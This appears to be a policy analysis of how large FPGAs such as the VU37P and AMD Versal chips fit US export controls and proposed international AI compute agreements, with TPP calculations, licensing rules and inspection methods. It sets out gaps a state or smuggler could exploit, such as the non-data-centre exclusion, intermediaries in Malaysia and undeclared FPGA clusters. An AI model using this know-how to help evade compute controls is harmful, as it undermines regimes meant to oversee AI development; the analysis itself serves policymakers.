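The test measures how much data a chip can move, not how much arithmetic it can do. It comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 states agree on common lists of military and dual-use goods, and it predates the controls on AI chips. In December 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2020) was already correcting errors it had made in 3A001 while adopting Wassenaar decisions from 2018.

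A limit on link speed is a poor measure of how useful a chip is for training. A chip with the VU37P's arithmetic and memory but only 15 transceivers could send 491 gigabits per second, just under the limit. In a pipeline with two neighbours, each link would get about 245 gigabits per second. Passing on the results for 4,096 tokens would take 1.1 milliseconds instead of Arctur's 0.47, which is still well under 1% of the computing time. Such a chip would fall outside 3A001.a.7 and train almost as well, at least in a pipeline. In practice, manufacturers give their largest FPGAs many transceivers because network and radar customers want them.

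Many smaller FPGAs fall under 3A991, a category for less sensitive electronics that exporters can normally send to civilian buyers in China without a licence. Others are classified as encryption products. On Altera's user forum, a staff member, Farabi_Altera, says one Agilex 5 chip is classified as 5A002, an encryption category unrelated to how fast a chip can train a model. The staff member adds that the exemptions available to the chip depend on a detailed review of its cryptographic functions.

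### Total processing performance

ECCN 3A090 measures arithmetic. Its main quantity is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-adds per second. The factor of two matches the convention on data sheets, so in practice TPP is the advertised TOPS or TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits. Three further rules affect the result:

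- If the two numbers being multiplied have different lengths, the longer one counts.
- If the chip supports several formats, the one with the highest TPP counts.
- Exporters add up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip, and take no credit for skipping zeros.

The second quantity, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type that manufacturers use at about 16 nanometres and below. A chip with only older, flat transistors has no such area, so presumably only the limit based on TPP alone can apply to it.

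| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

FPGAs have no general exemption. Note 3 to the entry lists field-programmable logic devices and "adaptive processors" among the covered chips, alongside GPUs and tensor processing units. The next table applies the formula to peak speeds from earlier sections.

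| Chip and type of arithmetic | Peak, trillions of operations per second | Bits that count | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VU37P, 18-bit float | 6.36 | 18 | 114 |
| VU37P, DSP blocks in INT8 | 28.1 | 8 | 225 |
| VU37P, DSP blocks at full width | 16.1 | 27 | 434 |
| VC1902, AI engines in INT8 | 133 | 8 | 1,064 |
| Stratix 10 NX, INT8 | 143 | 8 | 1,144 |
| VC2802, AI engines in INT8 | 202 | 8 | 1,616 |
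| VC2802, AI engines, 8-bit by 4-bit | 405 | 8 | 3,240 |
| A100, FP16 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |

The VU37P scores highest when its DSP blocks run at their full width of 27 by 18 bits. Few people would train a network at that width, but the formula gives higher scores to operations on longer numbers. Even this score is only about a quarter of the lowest threshold in 3A090.

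### The VC2802

The VC2802's TPP in INT8 is 1,616, only 1% above the 1,600 threshold, so its status depends on its die area. It would fall under 3A090.a with an area of up to 273 square millimetres, under 3A090.b with an area above 273 and up to 505, and under neither with a larger die. Counting the DSP blocks and programmable logic raises the TPP to about 1,825 and the area limits to 308 and 570 square millimetres.

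The classification is much clearer with the 8-bit by 4-bit figure, which gives a TPP of 3,240, because the rule requires exporters to use the highest value. On these numbers, a single-die VC2802 falls under 3A090.a if its die is no larger than 547 square millimetres, and under 3A090.b if it is larger. Standard lithography machines can't print a single die of more than about 858 square millimetres, and even at that size the density would be 3.8, which is high enough for 3A090.b.

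AMD appears to have reached a similar conclusion. Its annual report for 2023 lists the VC2802 and the related VE2802 among the products it could not ship to China without a licence under the new rules. If a chip meets both 3A090 and an older entry, its code usually ends in ".z", as in 3A001.z, and the AI-chip rules also apply to it.

### A theoretical maximum for programmable logic

TPP is easy to calculate for a GPU because the number of multipliers is fixed. On an FPGA, engineers can build more multipliers out of lookup tables, so TPP depends on what they build.

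A circuit that multiplies an n-bit number by an m-bit number takes an amount of logic roughly proportional to n × m. If n is the longer length, then for a fixed amount of logic

TPP ∝ n × 1 ÷ (n × m) = 1 ÷ m

so the score rises as the shorter number gets narrower. AMD's peaks for the programmable logic of the VC1902 fit this closely. The logic scores 29 × 8 = 232 in INT8 and 112 × 4 = 448 in INT4. With 1-bit numbers the formula would give about 1,800, more than the chip's AI engines, although the logic needed to add up the products would keep the real figure lower.

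This could change a chip's classification. The VC1902's AI engines score 1,064 and its DSP blocks about 109. With the INT8 figure for the logic, the total is 1,405, which is safely below the threshold. With the INT4 figure it is

1,064 + 109 + 448 = 1,621

which is just above. The chip would also need a performance density of at least 3.2 to fall under 3A090, but an exporter could no longer rule it out on TPP alone.

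The regulation treats a chip's peak performance as the highest value that the manufacturer claims in its published material, so an exporter doesn't have to consider every circuit the chip could implement. But this gives manufacturers some control over their chips' TPP. AMD publishes an INT4 figure for the VC1902's logic, and a competitor that left such a figure out of its brochure might get a lower TPP for a similar chip.

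The ambiguity doesn't matter for the VU37P. It has about 1.4 times as many lookup tables as the VC1902, so its logic would score about 650 in INT4 if it ran at the same speed, which is a generous assumption for an older chip. Adding 434 for the DSP blocks gives a total of less than 1,100.

A chip's TPP can also depend on how exporters count formats with shared exponents, such as MX6. The 2VE3858 has a peak of 369 TFLOPS in MX6, which gives a TPP of about 2,214 at six bits per value. Counting only the five bits that the multiplier handles, without the shared exponent, gives 1,845. The same chip scores 1,472 in BF16, so whether it exceeds 1,600 depends on whether exporters count MX6.

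### Chips not meant for data centres

Note 2 excludes a chip from 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Every FPGA and Versal chip in the tables is below 4,800, so whether Note 2 excludes them depends only on how they were designed and marketed. The wording fits FPGAs for cars, radar and cameras as well as it fits gaming GPUs, the more obvious case.

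The VC2802 is a weak candidate for the exclusion because AMD put this type of chip on a server card, the Alveo V70. The 2VE3858, a chip for cars, robots and cameras, is a much stronger one. The exclusion depends on the product, not the buyer's plans, so a state could mount thousands of these chips in server racks without changing their classification. At 30% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days would take about 42,000 2VE3858s, a number that a car manufacturer could plausibly order.

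This is probably the widest gap in the AI-chip rule for a state that wants reconfigurable hardware, but it is still narrow. The chips' sustained speed is in doubt, and they would have to stay below the limits in 3A001.a.7 to avoid a licence requirement for China. Even then, end-use controls could apply to an exporter who knew what the buyer was building.

### Memory in the same package

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a control on high-bandwidth memory, 3A090.c. It covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package or stack. The VU37P has two stacks with about 230 gigabytes per second each. A stack of this generation has an area of about 92 square millimetres, which gives

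230 ÷ 92 = 2.5

so a loose stack would be over the limit. Inside a VU37P it is not, because 3A090.c leaves out packages that combine memory with a logic chip if their main function is processing. BIS already has a separate test for processors, and without this exception a chip with modest arithmetic would count as controlled memory. The exception doesn't extend to a stack attached to a simple control chip, which would otherwise be an easy disguise.

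Buying FPGAs is therefore a legal way to obtain fast memory without triggering the HBM rule, although the 3A001.a.7 licence requirement still applies. A buyer would have to use the memory inside the FPGA package, because removing the stacks is difficult and can destroy them.

### How the AI-chip rule changed

When BIS created 3A090 in October 2022, it originally applied only to chips that reached 4,800 on a measure similar to TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links, which it could sell to China.

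A large FPGA could meet the rule's condition on link speed more easily than its condition on arithmetic speed. The VU37P's transceivers carry about 393 gigabytes per second each way, or 786 in total, but the chip's arithmetic was far too slow for the rule to apply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on links that October and introduced performance density. BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one large data-centre chip with several small ones of equal total computing power. Training on FPGAs relies on the same kind of substitution, but the density test doesn't cover ordinary FPGAs because they fall below the minimum TPP of 1,600. Their programmable wiring also takes up so much area that their density is low anyway. BIS evidently had smaller AI accelerators in mind rather than the substitution of 86 FPGAs for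 one H100.

Two more rules followed in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion Rule set out a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights, but it never took practical effect. The other rule placed new obligations on chip factories and has affected FPGA supply much more.

### What foundries must presume

A foundry makes chips that other companies design, and it may not know what a chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made with a process of 16 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. This presumption initially applies to FPGAs made this way, just as it does to GPUs.

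The original rule gave companies three ways to overcome it:

1. An approved or authorised designer certifies the chip's TPP and performance density.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging company confirms the same count.

For chips without HBM, the limit on transistors rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into each square millimetre gives a quick estimate of a chip's transistor count.

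AMD can use the first route because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists it as an approved designer, so the presumption does little to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, from making AMD's FPGAs. Designers based in Taiwan or certain friendly countries can count as authorised without being listed if they agree to report information through the foundry. From the end of 2026, they must also have applied for approval, and their temporary status then lasts 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed that deadline from April.

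The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, removed most of the ways Chinese FPGA companies could overcome the presumption. The two routes based on transistor counts are now closed to designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as well as to designers whose ultimate parent company is in any of these places (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from using shell firms in South-East Asia to order AI chips just below the limit.

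The effects were quick. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites two people who say that TSMC has halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below for customers without a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips need neither HBM nor advanced packaging. No mainland Chinese company is on the list of approved designers.

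A Chinese FPGA could therefore have only the arithmetic performance of a VU37P, far below the 3A090 thresholds, and TSMC would still have to treat it as an AI accelerator. Fudan's 28-nanometre copy of the Virtex-7 690T is about the most advanced type of FPGA that Chinese companies can still have made abroad. They would need a Chinese factory to make anything like the VU37P.

### Licences for China

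Exporters need a licence to send a 3A001.a.7 chip to China, whether the buyer is civilian or military. Two licence exceptions, one for shipments worth up to $5,000 and one for countries that pose less concern, apply only to Country Group B, which doesn't include China. A third exception, for civilian buyers in countries such as China, ended in 2020. BIS reviews applications case by case and considers whether the goods could strengthen China's military. It might approve FPGAs for a telecoms company with a long record, but would question an order for tens of thousands from an unknown data-centre operator.

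License applications for chips under 3A090 have usually faced a presumption of denial. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved some of these chips to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule's conditions include customer screening, testing in the United States and a 50% cap on volume. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), an analysis in *The Computer & Internet Lawyer*, notes that chips brought into the United States for testing would presumably face a 25% tariff first.

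The VC2802 is far below both limits, but so is Nvidia's H200, which BIS gives as an example. The H200 has roughly the same peak arithmetic as the H100 and more memory. A Chinese company able to meet the conditions would have little reason to ask for Versal chips. FPGAs become attractive again only if licences for better chips are hard to get.

Large FPGA clusters could also run into the control on supercomputers, which BIS introduced in October 2022. It requires a licence for many ordinary chips, including those in 3A001, if the exporter knows that they will go into a Chinese supercomputer. One definition of a supercomputer is a system with a peak of 200 PFLOPS in FP32 within 41,600 cubic feet, or about 1,180 cubic metres. If each FP32 multiplier takes two DSP blocks and there is enough logic for the rest, a VU37P at 500 megahertz has a peak of about 4.5 TFLOPS, so the limit is at

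200 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (4.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 44,000 chips

The 163 racks for a run of 10²⁵ operations would fit in that space and exceed the limit more than five times over. A cluster of 25,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, would stay below the limit. In either case, the exporter has to know about the project, and a buyer could split the order among several companies with different stated purposes.

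### Orders through other countries

The November 2026 rule widens the difference between how FPGAs and AI chips are treated outside China. The law firm analysis *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the rule formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restores the earlier licence requirements for advanced chips in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now require licences too, because buyers there might pass the chips on. Qualifying companies with American parents are exempt.

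These additions don't apply to an FPGA that falls only under 3A001.a.7. All five countries belong to Country Group B, so an exporter can normally send VU37Ps there without an individual licence. Selling to someone known to be buying for China remains illegal, but the seller doesn't have to submit each order to BIS in advance. A smuggler would find it easier to buy a thousand VU37Ps in Malaysia than a thousand H100s, but those VU37Ps would do the work of only about 12 H100s.

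The same rule covers remote access. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. In H100s that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 chips

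or, at a TPP of 3,240, about 3,700 VC2802s. In 100 days, 760 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The VC2802s would manage just under 10²⁴ even at 30%, so renting them instead would gain a Chinese company nothing.

VU37Ps don't count towards the threshold, because the control applies only to chips that meet 3A090 and to products containing them. The 250,000 VU37Ps needed for a training run of 10²⁵ operations have a combined TPP of about 108 million, nine times the threshold, but a foreign cloud company could rent them to a Chinese customer without triggering the control. Someone would first have to build an FPGA data centre of that size, and there is no obvious commercial reason to do so.

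### Russia and the European Union

US export law treats FPGAs and GPUs almost the same when the buyer is in Russia. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export any item on its control list to Russia, and BIS normally refuses. The rule covers VU37Ps and Versal chips, as well as small FPGAs with codes such as 3A991 or 5A002 that a civilian buyer elsewhere could often get freely. A second set of controls uses customs codes. The Agilex 5 chip in the Altera forum post has a code beginning 8542.39, which the United States, the EU and their partners place in the top tier of goods they want to keep out of Russian weapons.

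The EU uses the same 3A001.a.7 thresholds in its list of dual-use goods because its members also follow the Wassenaar lists. It has banned exports of listed goods to Russia since February 2022, with narrow exceptions, and later extended the ban to many electronic parts below the thresholds. Exporting large FPGAs to China requires an authorisation from the member state's authorities. AMD and Altera are American companies, so US rules usually still apply when a European distributor resells their chips.

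Arctur shows that a ban doesn't keep every chip out. Its builders have at least enough VU37Ps for a working machine, and they could have bought the chips before 2022 or through intermediaries. The Insider's reporting on FPGAs in Russian military technology suggests that supply continues. But a missile or drone needs only a few chips, while even a small language model would need 1,430 VU37Ps, which would have to come through the same channels.

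## FPGAs under an international compute agreement

Export controls restrict who can buy a chip. An international agreement on AI would also cover chips that a state already owns, so inspectors would need to know which chips to count. One of the most detailed proposals, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doesn't name FPGAs in its definitions but would probably cover any large cluster of them. Its limit is equivalent to about 2,500 VU37P FPGAs when measured by arithmetic speed, but only 160 when measured by memory.

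### The wording of the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². These rules would apply to any hardware. The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters. It counts operations in the format the chip uses, or as their FP16 equivalent if that is higher, so training in Arctur's 18-bit format would count in full.

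The draft agreement defines an "AI chip" as one designed primarily for AI, but the term may also include other hardware that can be "effectively repurposed". A "covered chip cluster" is a set of AI chips, or a networked cluster, with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Parties would have to keep these clusters in declared facilities that inspectors can visit.

Levin and colleagues have already repurposed the VU37P for training, though its effectiveness is disputable, since matching an H100 takes about 86 of the chips. That matters less under the notes to the MIRI draft, which say that no clear line separates AI chips from others. The notes require monitoring above the limit if the chips "could be configured for training or running AIs", which describes FPGAs almost literally.

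Whether FPGAs count as AI chips still affects how they can be sold. Under the MIRI draft, parties would have to give two weeks' notice before transferring AI chips. Other chips made at 28 nanometres or below could move freely between parties, but sales to outsiders would need authorisation. If FPGAs were classed as non-AI chips, a member state could buy as many as it liked and would have to declare them only once it had assembled a covered cluster. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, only the MIRI draft controls exports of non-AI chips.

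### Sixteen H100s in FPGAs

The draft sets the limit at 15,824 TFLOPS in FP16, a total processing performance (TPP) of 253,184, or 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. By peak speed, the equivalent number of VU37Ps is

15,824 ÷ 6.36 ≈ 2,490 chips

or about 26 Arctur blocks. The other measures give lower numbers:

| Measure | One VU37P | VU37Ps at the limit | Arctur blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 6.36 TFLOPS | 2,490 | 26 |
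| TPP, 18-bit float | 114 | 2,210 | 23 |
| TPP, INT8 | 225 | 1,130 | 12 |
| TPP, DSP blocks at full width | 434 | 580 | 6 |
| Memory | 8 GB | 160 | 1.7 |

The draft gives a formula for TPP but does not specify which number format to use when a chip supports several. US export rules use the format with the highest score, which here would set the limit at about 580 chips.

The memory limit is new. An earlier version of the definitions, *Article II* on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts only computing capacity. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that under the old wording, someone could in theory have trained a model on many small clusters connected over the internet, each below the computing limit. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of doing this.

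The change affects FPGAs much more than GPUs, though MIRI was not targeting FPGAs, because Arctur has so much memory relative to its speed. At the speed reported for Arctur, 160 VU37Ps would do less work than two H100s, taking about five months to reach 10²² operations and 43 years to reach 10²⁴. On optimistic assumptions, the MIRI draft estimates that 16 H100s would reach those totals in a week and two years, respectively.

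The memory limit could therefore cover many FPGAs that pose little risk. Ten AWS servers with eight VU47Ps each would reach the limit if they were in one building. Together they would have only about half the peak speed of a single H100, assuming a VU47P is as fast as a VU37P.

The new memory limit may not cover chips without HBM. MIRI describes it as applying to high-bandwidth memory, but the definition refers to "accelerator memory", which could include ordinary DDR. AMD's VC2802 uses DDR, but about 80 of these chips would reach the TPP limit even if their memory didn't count.

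### How other proposals would count FPGAs

Of the other proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, *A Narrow Path* would require a licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second and *Keep the Future Human* above 10¹⁸. If these limits apply to FPGAs, they correspond to about 16,000 and 157,000 VU37Ps at peak speed. The 250,000 chips needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁵ operations would exceed both limits.

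AI Futures Project's *Plan A* recommends a deal between the United States, China and other countries to develop superintelligence slowly and openly. Under the plan's pause, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Training on an undeclared FPGA cluster would break the last rule regardless of how the chips are classified, but inspectors who counted only AI accelerators might not find the cluster.

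A newer proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would have AI companies account for all their computing in GPU-hours. Its example includes Google's and Amazon's accelerators as well as Nvidia GPUs, so the method already has to convert between chip types. For FPGAs, the result would depend heavily on how the conversion is done. One H100-hour equals about 155 VU37P-hours by peak speed but only 86 by estimated sustained speed.

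Research on verification has mostly focused on accelerators and data centres. A 2024 RAND report on governance mechanisms built into chips covers items under US export codes 3A090 and 4A090, which do not include the VU37P FPGA. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists GPUs, TPUs, CPUs and ASICs among its abbreviations, but not FPGAs. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That goal would include FPGAs in data centres, so the verification methods would have to work on them too.

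### A chip that can change after an inspection

The owner of an FPGA that was routing network traffic during an inspection could load a training circuit the next day. Loading takes less than a second once engineers have built the bitstream. GPUs can also switch from running a model to training one in seconds, so inspectors would have to monitor how both kinds of chip are used over time.

Reconfiguration is a bigger problem for exemptions. A regime can safely exempt a network switch chip because its circuits are fixed, but an FPGA can later be reconfigured for AI training, whatever its current circuit does. An exemption for FPGAs would therefore have to depend on how few there are or on some control over what they load.

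Reconfigurability also weakens some of the restrictions that the MIRI draft would let inspectors impose, such as limits on numerical precision or operations per second, because the owner can load a circuit that uses different number formats. Limits on the bandwidth between chips would hold up better, because inspectors can check the cables. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes such limits as promising for separating inference from large training runs, and as harder to fool than other high-level measurements.

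Large FPGAs can already check a bitstream's digital signature before loading it. The owner writes a fingerprint of a public key into one-time fuses on the chip and can set the chip to reject anything not signed with the matching private key. Companies use this to protect their products from tampering. Under an agreement, inspectors could hold the private key, or share control of it with the owner, so that nobody could load a new circuit without the inspectors' approval.

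This would work best for new chips. Fuses that an owner has already set can't be reset, so inspectors might have to replace some older chips or monitor them in other ways. A valid signature also doesn't show what a circuit does. An approved bitstream might contain an overlay, which can run new software, so inspectors would have to review the design before signing it. A state might also be able to defeat the chip's security. The MIRI draft makes this point about the security features of current AI chips, and the same caution is warranted for FPGAs.

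Methods that work from outside the chip avoid these problems. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps that record the data entering and leaving machines. Verifiers then recompute a random sample in an isolated facility and compare the results. To check an FPGA's output, verifiers would have to reproduce the circuit's exact rounding, including any unusual number format. Ordinary processors would do this slowly, but the sample could be small.

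### A room of chip-emulation machines

Chip designers test new processors on emulation machines built from large FPGAs, so they have an innocent reason to own many of these chips. Each revision of a design needs new bitstreams, so frequent reconfiguration is normal. The designs are valuable trade secrets, and a company would strongly resist showing them to foreign inspectors.

A room with 1,000 of the VU19Ps that many of these machines use would have a peak of 2.7 PFLOPS if each DSP block worked as fast as in Arctur. That is less than the peak of three H100s. The FPGAs would need about 16 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and probably longer for a large model because they have no HBM.

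Measured by peak speed, a room with about 5,800 VU19Ps would reach the MIRI limit. Even then, it would take nearly three years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors could therefore stop after counting the chips in most emulation rooms, without learning what is being designed there.

Rooms above the limit are harder to check. The MIRI draft allows lighter checks where AI use is unlikely, and more automated methods with less physical access at sensitive sites. Inspectors could, for example, measure power and network traffic, since training repeats the same cycle of computing and exchanging data for weeks, while the traffic in an emulation machine depends on the chip under test. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some methods of classifying workloads are highly specific to current AI training, so they would need to be tested again on FPGAs.

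Inspectors might have a second reason to visit an emulation room, because the draft restricts research on faster or more efficient AI chips and such chips would be tested there. The restriction would not apply to a company designing phone processors.

### What inspectors could count

Two American companies, AMD and Altera, make most of the large FPGAs suited to training. Under the MIRI draft, the search for hidden chips would start with several years of sales records from chip and server manufacturers. AMD is already covered as a GPU maker, so it could supply its FPGA records at the same time. Tracing FPGAs to their final owners would be harder than tracing accelerators, because distributors sell FPGAs in small lots and many end up inside radars or telecoms equipment. An order for a large training run would still stand out, since it could take up years of production.

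FPGAs with HBM also depend on a narrow supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only three companies make this memory. Under the draft, inspectors would follow the memory through production and packaging, so they would see it going into FPGAs. They might not flag these FPGAs, because the draft relies on large amounts of HBM and specialised matrix circuits to identify AI chips. The VU37P, for example, has 8 gigabytes of HBM and no such circuits.

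Power use would give away a large fleet. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is about 10,000 H100-equivalents. For Arctur, at 11 kilowatts per block, it is

10,000 ÷ 11 ≈ 909 blocks

or about 87,000 FPGAs. Together they would sustain the speed of only about 1,000 H100s, so an FPGA site becomes visible at roughly a tenth of the computing power. The 29-megawatt fleet for a run of 10²⁵ operations would be well above the threshold. Its racks would take up little room, so floor space is a weaker clue.

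Satellites would be less useful for finding smaller fleets. The 25,000 FPGAs needed to reach 10²⁴ operations in 100 days would draw about 3 megawatts. In one test, a program that identifies data centres in satellite images missed all four sites below 10 megawatts. Inspectors would then have to rely on sales records and what people tell them.

An FPGA project would need technicians and suppliers, as any data centre does, and the MIRI draft would have inspectors interview them. It would also need circuit designers with unusual skills and design software licensed by the manufacturer. These are useful leads for inspectors, but many engineers use the same software for ordinary products, and AI agents may reduce the number of specialists a project needs.

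### How much other hardware matters

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending Plan A, argues that combining hundreds of small chips to equal one H100 makes little economic sense. Its reason is that latency and memory problems make small chips much less useful than their raw speed suggests. The conclusion is sound for FPGAs, but for a different reason. Arctur largely avoids those problems, but its FPGAs are still uneconomic because their peak speed is low.

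In the *Summary* (2026) of its verification work, MIRI also judges most CPUs, and most GPUs outside data centres, too weak to need monitoring for now, but it expects states to revise this as algorithms improve. Its *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement says the limits are meant to exclude most household and personal use.

Two arguments also support watching a wider range of chips. According to the MIRI draft, risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that distributed training may make it hard to exempt even data centres with a few hundred AI chips. Neither argument is specifically about FPGAs, but both would apply to a large enough fleet of them.

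Missing GPUs would be a much bigger concern than FPGAs when an agreement began. AMD and Altera make an estimated 117,000 or so large FPGAs a year, which together can do the work of about 1,400 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million AI accelerators might remain unaccounted for after a search of public information.

FPGAs could matter more later if algorithms kept improving. Under the MIRI draft's assumption that training needs a third as many operations each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²² in three years. About 930 VU37Ps could train it in 100 days. Together they would be below the draft's limit on peak speed but far above its limit on memory. Eleven H100s could train the model in the same time and would be below both limits.
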